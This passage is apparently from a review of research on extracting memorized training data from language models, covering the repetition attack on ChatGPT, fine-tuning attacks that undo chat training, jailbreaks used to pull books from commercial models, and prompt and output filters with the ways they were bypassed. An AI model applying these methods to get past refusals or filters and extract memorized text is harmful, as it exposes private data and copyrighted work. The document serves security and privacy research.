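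The stability of longer words also fits this explanation. If a word has two tokens, every average mixes two different values, however long the run, so its tokens do not come to resemble a first token in the same way. Yona and colleagues found that some inputs without exact repetition can put a model into the same state, so a filter that only detects repeated words does not fix the weakness.

### Evidence from other models

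To check that the sink neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set their output to zero in LLaMA-2 and gave the model 1,200 repeats of each of several tokens. The unusually large states shrank sharply, both for the first token and for the repeated ones. Similar interventions worked in three other models, although the number of repeats needed to create a sink varied:

| Model | Repeats needed |
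|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

The last two models in the table are instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning evidently does not remove the mechanism. Gu and colleagues compared base and chat models by measuring the share of attention heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. In LLaMA-2 7B, the share was 92.5% in the base version and 92.9% in the chat version. Mistral 7B showed the largest change, from 97.5% in the base version to 88.3% in the chat version. Sinks form during pre-training, and chat training leaves them mostly unchanged.

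In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) later provided some of the strongest evidence for the marking step. They forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as a first token must. In LLaMA-2 7B, the share of heads for which this token acted as a sink rose from under 1% to 84%. Intervening in only the first three layers had at least 90% of the effect of intervening in all of them, which is consistent with the mark forming early.

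They then gave five models sequences of 64 identical tokens with nothing in front of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position acquired the very large values normally found at the first token. When the researchers replaced the second or third token, only the positions before the replacement kept those values. The pattern was clear in three of the five models, weaker in Mistral 7B and weakest in a small Pythia model. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports a similar result in the open model Qwen3-4B, where every position in repeated input behaved like a sink.

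When Gu and colleagues fed models a single repeated token, the first token stopped being an attention sink in the LLaMA and Mistral models, because every token had the same state and attention spread across them all. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, the first token remained a sink in 62% of heads, down from 77% for natural text. This is probably because GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the token at each position, so two copies of "poem" never have quite the same state. LLaMA and Mistral use position only when comparing queries with keys, so identical tokens can have identical states.

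The convergence theorem covers only position schemes that act on queries and keys. Yona and colleagues write that essentially all schemes in practical use do this, but GPT-2's learned position vectors do not. GPT-3 used learned position vectors too, and OpenAI has not disclosed the design of ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo. If that model kept GPT-3's scheme, its failure may resemble LLaMA's but have a somewhat different cause.

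In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks, and Yona and colleagues do not know why. Such differences between tokens might be one reason some words worked much better than others on ChatGPT, but nobody has compared the two patterns. The researchers also found that the first layer's exact behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2, though the other models shared the broader pattern of sink neurons.

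Repeated input can also alter a model's predictions in other ways. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) found that attention can build up on a repeated block in the middle of an input. This resembles an attention sink, but the paper does not attribute it to the same mechanism.

### The corrective edit

Because the unwanted sinks depend on a few neurons, Yona and colleagues could suppress them without retraining the model. In LLaMA-2, they changed one neuron. As the model processes the prompt, they record that neuron's output at the second token, where it is usually ordinary, and substitute that value at every later position, including those of generated tokens. The first token keeps its sink, which matters because removing the initial tokens badly damages a model's performance.

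In the researchers' example, the unedited model stopped repeating "company" and began to describe a company, while the edited model kept repeating the word. They tested the edit's side effects on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its other scores changed by less than 0.3 points. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each benchmark.

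Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for LLaMA-2, but the uniform drop in Mistral suggests a small but real loss in performance. Standard benchmarks are also unlikely to detect damage to tasks with long, repetitive inputs, such as tables or logs, where the edit can change the most.

The only evidence that the edit works is a few example outputs. The researchers did not measure how often edited models still break off, or whether they emit less memorized text. They also point out that the edit does not remove the underlying limitation. The prompt's share of attention still shrinks as the run grows, so a long enough run should eventually cause trouble even with the sink neuron under control.

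### From breaking off to memorized text

The mechanism explains why a model stops repeating, but not why the text that follows is sometimes memorized, a limitation Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of leakage comes from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. After 50 repeats of "as", it wrote a short explanation of 3D printing, which they describe as a rephrasing of a web page in its training set. The longest run of words the two texts share is "model is then sliced into", far short of a 50-token match. A model could have written the paragraph from general information about 3D printing, so the example shows that Pythia broke off but is not evidence of verbatim memorization.

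Other outputs in the same study look even less like recovered documents. Asked to repeat "poem", LLaMA-1 drifted in one case through "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes" until it was repeating "rhyming". In another, it wrote a few sentences about social change in nineteenth-century America and then kept repeating them. If breaking off simply returned a model to the start of a new document, its output should look more like a base model's unprompted text, which contains some copied passages. Many of these outputs still show traces of the repetition, so the reset may be only partial.

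*Retracing the Past* looks for a signal that separates memorized text from the rest. Its authors, Ko and colleagues, gave the base model LLaMA-2 70B 500 repetition prompts, and it broke off in 78% of cases. They tracked the model's uncertainty at each step, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token and 6.64 bits when it is choosing among 100 equally likely ones. Ko and colleagues observed that the model's uncertainty rose sharply and stayed high just before it emitted memorized text. When it broke off into nonsense or kept repeating the word, the rise was usually smaller or shorter.

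High uncertainty could plausibly lead to memorized text because a model that is unsure how to continue may choose the opening words of a memorized passage more or less at random, then carry on with it. But the evidence from repetition is thin. Only 0.2% of the outputs from LLaMA-2 70B contained a verbatim match, and the researchers' averages come from two other extraction methods. In one, uncertainty averaged 6.64 bits before memorized text and 6.10 bits in outputs without any. The gap was much wider in the other, at 7.21 bits against 3.81. The researchers claim only that memorized text doesn't seem to appear without high uncertainty, not that high uncertainty is enough to produce it.

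### Why ChatGPT leaked more than other models

Breaking off and leaking training data are separate problems. In Ko and colleagues' repetition test, LLaMA-1 65B, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo (another open base model) and three chat models from the Llama family produced no verbatim matches. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite about 69%, but that only about 0.2% of the resulting text was memorized, compared with about 3% for ChatGPT under attack.

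Nasr and colleagues' proposed explanation is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's model on the same documents many times. There is some support for this, since repeated training increases leakage. Also, gpt-3.5-turbo and the instruct model yielded new memorized strings at similar rates, both faster than any open model in the study. This may be because they share a base model that memorized an unusually large amount of text.

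Many training passes could explain how much text a model has memorized, but not why repeating a token makes the model output it. LLaMA 65B's developers had also over-trained it, and with random Wikipedia prompts it copied nearly as much text as the instruct model. But Ko and colleagues found verbatim matches in 7% of its outputs from random Wikipedia prompts and in none from repetition. LLaMA broke off from repeating as ChatGPT did, but the text that followed was almost never memorized.

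Something else must differ, such as the model's size, how it represents position, how it uses boundary tokens or the details of its chat training. Chat training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Llama chat models did not leak under repetition either. To test the role of training passes, researchers could train otherwise identical open models for different numbers of passes and compare what each writes after it breaks off. For ChatGPT itself, they would need access to its internal states, which only OpenAI has.

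## Whether chat training removed the memorized text or hid it

The repetition attack showed that gpt-3.5-turbo had kept some memorized text, but not how much of the base model's memorized text had survived chat training or why ordinary prompts did not extract it. The attack also gave outside researchers their first list of passages that were almost certainly in ChatGPT's training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used that list to run the usual test of discoverable memorization on the model, even though its training set is secret.

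### The paired completion test

"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" tested gpt-3.5-turbo on the 1,000 longest strings that the attack had recovered, prompting it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. The model completed the string exactly in 3.5% of cases and got no more than five tokens wrong in another 4%. It had produced every one of these strings after the repetition prompt, so this standard test missed more than 90% of the passages it had memorized.

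The researchers then gave the same 1,000 openings to the instruct model. It completed 75% of them exactly and 84% to within five words.

OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the two models on different examples, yet both had memorized the same passages. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the text during the pre-training they presumably share. The content of the strings fits this, since a website's terms of service would be an unlikely choice of example for fine-tuning an assistant. The researchers also suggested why the text survived. Models do forget memorized text when training moves on to other data, but earlier work found that this can take several passes over the new data. Fine-tuning is often orders of magnitude shorter than pre-training, which leaves little time for forgetting.

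For these 1,000 strings, the difference between 3.5% and 75% is in behaviour rather than memory, because the chat model had memorized the text but usually did not produce it when given the opening.

The test cannot show whether chat training removed or hid the rest of the memorized text, because it included only strings that the chat model had already leaked. Suppose that a base model had memorized 10,000 passages, that chat training erased 6,000 and hid 4,000, and that an attack recovered 1,000 of the hidden ones. A paired test on those 1,000 would find every one still present. The result would be the same if chat training had erased nothing and hidden all 10,000. The test therefore proves that chat training hides some text, but it cannot measure how much chat training erased.

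Using the longest strings probably raised the instruct model's score too. Longer strings allow longer prompts, and Carlini and colleagues had found that GPT-Neo completed twice as many passages when prompted with 450 tokens instead of 50. A passage that a model has reproduced at length is also likely to be strongly memorized. The 75% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the chat model's memorized text the instruct model shares.

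A fairer test would take passages that the base model had memorized and measure how many the chat model could still produce. For ChatGPT, this would require access to the unreleased base model and a way to bypass the chat behaviour for any chosen passage. The repetition attack does not meet the second requirement, because the attacker cannot choose which text it returns.

### Training the chat behaviour away

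In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a more general method. They trained the chat behaviour away rather than looking for a prompt that would get past it. Using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of a model on examples the customer supplies, they taught gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 to continue a text instead of replying to it.

The experiment distinguishes the two explanations better than a prompt can. Briefly training the model to continue other text might bring the memorized passages back if chat training had only taught it to answer instead of continuing, but could not if chat training had deleted them.

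The researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on two sets of 1,000 examples. One set held random documents from The Pile, and the other held strings extracted by the repetition attack, which the model had certainly memorized. They then gave each tuned model 1,000 random five-token openings from Wikipedia and counted the output tokens that were part of 50-token matches with AUXDATASET, excluding any match with the tuning data. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 Chat, whose base model is public.

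| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on Pile documents | Tuned on extracted strings | Non-chat model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% (instruct model) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% | None |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% (its base model) |

After the researchers tuned GPT-3.5 on the extracted strings, nearly a quarter of its outputs contained a copied passage. Counting each 50-token string only once lowers its copying rate from 16.87% to 16.61%, so the model was not just repeating a few passages. The copied passages from the tuned models had a median length of about 500 characters, and the longest was 2,610 characters, close to the output limit the researchers set.

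The intervention was tiny compared with the training it undid. The GPT-3.5 experiment cost $3 and the GPT-4 one $30.

The repetition attack had not worked on GPT-4, so an auditor who relied on that attack might have decided that GPT-4 had memorized little, or that OpenAI had removed the text. After tuning, GPT-4 reproduced memorized text at about two thirds of GPT-3.5's rate, even though the extracted strings in its tuning set had come from GPT-3.5.

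### Where 150, 210 and 900 come from

Nasr and colleagues say that the repetition attack made gpt-3.5-turbo emit training data 150 times as often as before. For fine-tuning they give two multiples, 210 and "over 900", because they divide the same result, 16.87%, by different baselines.

The 0.08% in the table comes from the run of 1,000 prompts, and 16.87 divided by 0.08 is about 210. The earlier run of 50 million tokens gave 0.02%, and 16.87 divided by 0.02 is about 840. The published "over 900" fits if the unrounded rate was just under 0.019%. The multiple of 150 also uses that larger run as its baseline, so it can be compared directly with the 900. Their ratio, about 6, agrees with the researchers' report that fine-tuning produced 5.9 times as much memorized text as the repetition attack.

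The two baselines differ partly by chance. The small run had at most about a hundredth as many tokens as the large run, and one more or one fewer matching output would have changed gpt-3.5-turbo's rate by about a third.

The instruct model also scored about three times as high in the small run. About 48 of its outputs there contained a match, far too many to be chance if the true rate were the lower one. Some detail of the set-up must have changed, perhaps the length of the outputs or the version of the model, but the researchers do not explain the difference.

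The ratio of 210 is a fair comparison because both rates come from the same kind of run. But its denominator is based on only three matching outputs, so the true ratio could plausibly be between about 70 and 1,000. The plain counts are more reliable. About 3 outputs in 1,000 contained a copied passage before tuning, and about 237 in 1,000 did afterwards.

### Whether tuning restored the text or taught it

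The researchers searched the tuning data for the tuned models' outputs to check whether the models were reciting text they had just learned. GPT-3.5, after tuning on the extracted strings, produced no 50-token run that occurred in them. Of the 195,382 distinct 50-token runs GPT-4 produced, 94 (0.048%) occurred in its tuning data, and these were lists of two-letter combinations in alphabetical order. Models tuned on Pile documents very rarely repeated them. A model cannot learn a passage word for word from examples that do not contain it, so the matched text must have been in the parameters before tuning.

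Even if tuning did not teach GPT-3.5 the passages, it may have taught the model to recite, and this weaker form of the objection is more plausible. GPT-3.5 copied about four times as much after tuning on the extracted strings as after tuning on Pile documents, and nearly seven times as much as the instruct model. It had already memorized every passage in the extracted set, so it could do well on the examples by recalling the rest of each one, and that habit may have carried over to other text.

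The 16.87% is therefore better read as a measure of how much text someone can extract from the model than as the rate at which its base model would have copied training data. Tuning on ordinary documents comes closer to simply reversing the chat behaviour. It gave 4.27% for GPT-3.5 and 4.8% for GPT-4, comparable to 2.48% for the instruct model and 4.11% for the Llama 2 base model.

The tuned models' outputs also look like those of base models. Most outputs began with text that matched nothing, and the first memorized token came on average at position 71 for GPT-3.5 and 104 for GPT-4. A model that had only learned to recite on request would presumably have started reciting sooner.

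In a second kind of test on tuned models, the researchers targeted particular documents. They tuned GPT-3.5 to continue longer openings, then gave it the beginnings of extracted strings that they had kept out of the tuning data. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of them. The untuned chat model did so for 3.5% in the similar 2023 test. The two tests cut the strings at different points, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. This result is the clearest evidence in either paper that chat training hid the memorized text.

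These strings, too, were selected because they had already leaked once. The researchers also tested excerpts from published books, which they had not selected that way. The tuned GPT-3.5 completed 50 tokens for about 4% of the excerpts, and a tuned GPT-4 did so for about 6%. Both figures are minimums, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the excerpts were in the training data.

The results of a test on newspaper articles also depended on how the researchers chose the documents. They gave tuned GPT-4 models the headline and first 400 characters of articles named in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, and the models reproduced parts of many of them. The models were less successful with articles picked at random from the same period, presumably because the newspaper had chosen examples that it knew OpenAI's models would reproduce.

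### What Llama 2 did not get back

The researchers could not compare a tuned OpenAI chat model with its own base model. They could do so for Llama 2 at three sizes, and tuning did not bring the chat model back to the base model's extraction rate at any of them.

| Llama 2 size | Base model | Chat model | Chat model tuned on Pile documents | Chat model tuned on extracted strings | Best tuned rate as share of base rate |
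|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 43% |
| 13B | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.95% | 68% |
| 70B | 4.11% | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 35% |

Nasr and colleagues infer that some memorized data may be harder to extract and that stronger attacks might recover it. The figures fit just as well if Meta's chat training erased part of the text. Either way, they are the best evidence in the two papers that chat training did more than hide memorized text that was still intact.

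The shortfall may be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers did not tune the base models on the same examples. If tuning on extracted strings teaches a model to recite, a base model tuned the same way would have copied more than 4.11%, and the chat model would have fallen further short of it.

Other differences could make Llama 2 appear to have lost more memorized text than it did. The extracted strings came from ChatGPT, so Llama 2 may not have memorized many of them, which would have made its examples less effective for training recall. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and the researchers guessed that it resembles LoRA, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Other settings might have restored more recall. The results for Pile documents rest on two to four matching outputs per model, too few to rank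 the three model sizes.

An advantage of LoRA as an experimental tool is that it leaves the original parameters unchanged, so any passage that reappears after tuning must already have been in the chat model.

The table also compares only how often models copy text, and two models can copy equally often but have memorized different passages. A tuned model could regain half its base model's rate after losing much more than half of the passages, if it recites the remaining ones more often. For an open model, a researcher could settle this by listing the passages that the base model produces and trying each one on the tuned chat model. Nasr and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

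### Whole books from production models

Fine-tuning changes a model, which leaves some room for argument about what the original contained. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, avoided this problem by using only prompts on commercial models available in August and September 2025. They chose thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. For each, they supplied the opening, usually a sentence or two, and asked the model to continue. If it began correctly, they kept asking for more until it refused, reached the end or used up a set number of requests.

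Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them by trying randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

They measured success by the share of the book's words that came out nearly verbatim and in the right order. Only stretches with at least 100 matching words counted, and small gaps within a stretch did not break it. This is a much stricter rule than the 50-token match, and it probably undercounts, since it ignores text that comes out in the wrong order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

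| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

At least for this book, chat training had clearly not removed the text from Claude, Gemini or Grok. The few words the researchers provided could not have supplied the rest, and nobody had trained the models further.

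GPT-4.1's 4.0% is much weaker evidence of how much text it memorized. The model reproduced text until the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue, so the figure reflects where the refusals began.

Extraction worked unusually well on Harry Potter. In most of the experiments on in-copyright books, the researchers recovered 10% or less of the text. They did extract almost the whole text of four books from Claude, two in copyright and two in the public domain. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so the results don't describe books in general. They also report only the best run for each model and book, with settings that differed between models, and they warn against using the figures to rank the companies. Since none of the four models has a public base model, the experiment cannot show how much more they could have recited before chat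 training.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025. When they checked again three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Fine-tuning and the recall of books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in a given author's style, a task that a writing assistant might plausibly perform. They then gave the tuned models summaries of passages from books that were not in the tuning data. The test covered 81 books by 47 authors. For each passage of 300 to 500 words, they collected 100 outputs and searched them for runs of words that also occur in the book.

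Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside at least one matching run of five or more words, pooled over all outputs. Before tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After tuning, coverage reached 85% to 90% for some books, and single runs exceeded 460 words.

Models tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced long passages by more than thirty other writers. Tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, while tuning on machine-written stories led the models to reproduce far less. Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning on text from pre-training is what restores a model's access to what it memorized. This resembles the earlier finding that tuning on extracted strings worked much better than tuning on random Pile documents.

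Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the headline figures. Cooper co-authored both papers by Nasr and colleagues and the book study by Ahmed and colleagues, and wrote the note after current and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about the paper. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text and that the long runs are genuine extraction, but objects to the coverage measure.

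The main complaint is that five-word matches are too short. They fall far below the 50-token rule, and two writers can easily produce the same five words independently. Pooling 100 outputs per passage makes chance matches more likely, because it compares each book with about a hundred times its own length in generated text. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 book-model pairs showed coverage of 20% to 51% even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the passage in question.

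The prompts may also supply some of the matching words. A summary contains names, events in their original order and some of the book's phrases. Liu and colleagues discount any five-word run that appears in the prompt, but a model can assemble a match from shorter pieces. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book contains that sentence, the procedure counts eight words as memorized.

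Cooper argues that the missing check is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which Cooper and colleagues recommend for all extraction claims. The nearest substitute suggests that the false matches are not trivial. After tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before, but its longest run stayed at 18 words. Some of the extra coverage may be real memory, but the model produced none of the longer runs that would confirm it.

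Liu and colleagues answer part of this in what seems to be a later version of the paper. They added a control that scores books against unrelated books and the outputs generated for them, and they report that chance matches fall well below their results. They also found almost no correlation between how much of a passage its summary revealed and how long a run the model copied. The control measures how often common phrases coincide but, as described, does not test what a model can do with a summary of an unseen book. The correlation is weak evidence about the five-word runs because it uses only each passage's longest match.

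The same version breaks coverage down by run length, which allows a stricter measure. When the researchers tuned the models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. About three quarters of that coverage was in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% was in runs of 50 words or more, which amounts to just under 3% of the average book. Including all the runs of 20 to 49 words raises the figure to about 6%, though only some of those would pass the 50-token test.

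A few books are far above that average. Runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Neither chance nor a plot summary can explain copying on that scale. The paper also found that 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarized, which is further evidence against leakage from the prompt.

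Cooper also objects that the paper gives no costs, and estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500. The cost matters for the legal question of whether anyone would use such a model instead of buying the book, especially since the user needs the book to write the summaries, but it matters much less for what the model has stored.

Liu and colleagues examined this question using Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base and instruction-tuned versions. They measured coverage of the same books at each stage. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model, with runs of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned model it fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and after tuning on Murakami it rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the tuning text was entirely English.

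The recovery shows that much of the memorized text survived chat training. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that alignment hides memorization rather than removing it. But as with Llama 2, the recovery was incomplete, and the missing text could either have been erased or not been reached by this particular tuning. Short matches inflate the scores at every stage, so the percentages don't show how much text is missing. The instruction-tuned model's scores are close to what GPT-4o reached after tuning on machine-written stories, so they may reflect little real recall.

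### Text learned during chat training

A model could also memorize the examples used in chat training, just as it memorizes web pages. A company may consider those examples more sensitive than its web data, because it has often paid people to write them and has never published them.

The extraction experiments on ChatGPT could detect very little of this kind of text, because AUXDATASET holds only public web collections. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the extracted strings came from pre-training, but that conclusion covers only the strings their method could detect.

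Their later experiments provide a limited test, using tuning data they chose themselves. The overlap check found that the tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recited almost none of it. But each model was tuned on only 1,000 examples, and the prompts were random scraps of Wikipedia unrelated to those examples. A user who began a request the same way as a tuning example might get more of the data. GPT-2 reproduced memorized passages far more reliably when Carlini and colleagues supplied the text that came before them.

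A proper test is possible with open models whose developers have published their tuning examples as well as their web text. A researcher would prompt the model with the start of a conversation and search the tuning set for the reply. Exact matching would work poorly because many tuning examples answer common questions. A model can reproduce the substance of an answer in different words, and two people could easily write the same short answer. The test would therefore need the matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose, with similar conversations that the model had never seen.

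## Patches, filters and removal during training

The researchers who found the repetition attack used a distinction from software security to explain why blocking it would not be enough. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses the flaw. Suppose a website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor can then type a command that deletes a table. Rejecting every request that contains "drop table" would stop that attack, but another command would work because the site would still paste visitors' text into its commands.

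The repetition prompt exploited two vulnerabilities that the researchers identified in ChatGPT: the model memorizes training text, and it can diverge. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorization as a property of a model's output probabilities, which are unusually high for certain sequences from the training data. Blocking a prompt does not change those probabilities.

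A developer can act on the prompt, the model's tendency to diverge, its output, or what it memorizes. The one-neuron edit to LLaMA-2, for example, makes the model less likely to diverge but does not remove the text it has memorized.

### What OpenAI changed

Much of the public record of OpenAI's response comes from Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products. Breitenbach and Wood report that Dropbox engineers had been testing repeated text since April 2023 because it could make a model ignore a product's instructions. By November 2023, when the preprint on the repetition attack came out, OpenAI had begun to reject prompts that contained many copies of a single token.

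The filter did not catch repeated sequences of two tokens. In January 2024, the Dropbox engineers sent GPT-3.5 a two-token string 2,048 times, and it replied with text from the manual of jq, a program for processing data files. GPT-4 responded to another repeated phrase with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Dropbox told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter also blocked repeated sequences of several tokens.

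These results show that divergence was still possible after the first patch, but they are weaker evidence of how much an attacker could have extracted. Breitenbach and Wood count over 100 matching tokens in the jq reply, but these come from four separate stretches, the longest with 43 tokens, so none would pass the 50-token test. The Genesis passage was close to one modern translation but did not match it exactly, and it did not appear every time. The engineers did not measure how often either prompt produced memorized text.

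The jq result also seems to conflict with the finding that multi-token words never made gpt-3.5-turbo diverge. But Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the word over and over, whereas the Dropbox prompt already contained thousands of copies.

OpenAI also set a time limit on long replies. Dropbox had found that GPT-4 would repeat a two-word phrase for more than ten minutes, which could be expensive for the service's operator. A time limit does little to prevent extraction, because gpt-3.5-turbo usually diverged within a few hundred repetitions.

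The evidence for the ChatGPT website is a press report. In *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flags requests to repeat words forever as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. The warning may deter people who want to keep their accounts, but it does not show that the model itself has changed.

In their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues state that a patch has stopped their particular divergence attack, but that the general problem of divergence remains. They expect their fine-tuning attack to be harder to block without significant changes to fine-tuning services. Newer production models still diverge often, as Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 showed.

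### Filters on the output

Unlike a prompt filter, an output filter does not need to anticipate the attack. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has for years let users turn on an output filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. The filter rejects suggestions that share about 150 characters with a training example.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to see what would still get through. Their method, MemFree, checks each token before the model emits it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence that occurs in the training data, MemFree sets its probability to zero and the model chooses another, so the output cannot contain any ten-token sequence on the filter's list.

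The check has to be fast, so MemFree stores the list in a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a sequence, a program computes several positions from the sequence's text and sets those bits to one. To look up a sequence, the program computes the positions the same way and checks the bits. If any bit is zero, the sequence is not on the list, and if all are one, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those bits. Errors can therefore block some original text but never let a listed sequence through. For The Pile, a filter of all ten-token sequences took up 40.5 gigabytes, and one that left out sequences occurring only once took up 1.6 gigabytes.

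MemFree made the output of GPT-Neo models much less similar to the training text, with no measured loss of performance on other tasks. But some outputs were still close copies. The filter has to change only about one token in ten to prevent a ten-token match, so a 50-token passage can pass with five tokens changed. The model often made the smallest change available, such as a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" for "and", and then returned to the memorized passage.

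Copilot's filter had the same weakness. When the researchers gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, it stopped before completing the function. When they wrote the same opening as a comment, or with French variable names, Copilot produced the rest. Its output also got past the filter without these prompt changes when Copilot changed capital letters or replaced tabs with spaces.

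These failures also affect measurement. Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as a near copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. By this standard, GPT-Neo had memorized up to twice as many passages as exact matching found. Ahmed and colleagues obtained long reproductions of books from commercial models, but these were often inexact too, so an exact filter could miss much of this text.

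A developer could also block near copies, but would then block more text that the model had not memorized. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) used the same 0.75 threshold on Python functions from the training data of OLMo 3 32B. OLMo completed 1.6% of them nearly verbatim, and a control model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% were reproduced by OLMo but not by the control. The other functions OLMo reproduced may have been standard code that any good model would predict, or code that the control had also seen.

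A ten-token filter would have reduced the measured rate of copying in ChatGPT almost to zero, because a 50-token match cannot occur without a ten-token one, but the model would have memorized just as much. Copilot's longer threshold of 150 characters would protect privacy poorly, since phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter. Output filters also protect only models that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out.

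### Leaving text out and removing duplicates

The surest way to stop a model from memorizing a document is not to train on it. In 2025, a Swiss group of universities and a national computing centre released Apertus, a family of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they excluded pages whose owners had opted out of collection by AI companies, and applied the January 2025 opt-outs to older scrapes too. They also filtered out personal information. Such filters can miss details in unusual formats, and an excluded page may have copies on other sites.

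Removing repeated documents from the training data, or deduplication, is a milder measure. Models are much more likely to memorize repeated text, so it ought to help. The Pythia models offer a direct test, because their developers trained each size on both the original Pile and a deduplicated version. Nasr and colleagues sampled a billion tokens from each:

| Model | Output tokens in a 50-token match | Unique strings found | Estimated total strings |
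|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

For the smaller model, the estimated total fell by 5%, but the share of copied output rose by more than a quarter. For the larger model, the estimated total did not change. These totals are rough Good-Turing estimates, so the 5% drop may mean little.

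Nasr and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to deduplication that was too coarse. A program that compares whole documents will keep a thousand different web pages that all end with the same legal notice, and the model will still train on the notice a thousand times. The researchers do not know why the rate of copying rose. It may have risen because a deduplicated collection is smaller, so a model trained on the same number of tokens trains on each remaining document more often.

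Duplicates also persist in newer training sets. Barmina and colleagues looked up the long passages that OLMo 3 had copied and found that few occurred only once in its training data. Many of the repeats were in near-duplicate documents stored next to each other.

### Skipping tokens in the loss

A developer can also keep a document and change how the model learns from it. The Goldfish loss, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues used in a modified form for Apertus, leaves some tokens out of the training objective:

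L(θ) = −Σᵢ gᵢ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other token. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but training does not reward it for predicting them. The rule must skip the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, because otherwise the model would learn on one pass what it had missed on another.

When the training loss skips some tokens, the model has to guess them from its general knowledge of language to recite a passage. If the loss skips one token in ten and the model guesses each one correctly 60% of the time, it will get all five skipped tokens in a 50-token passage right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

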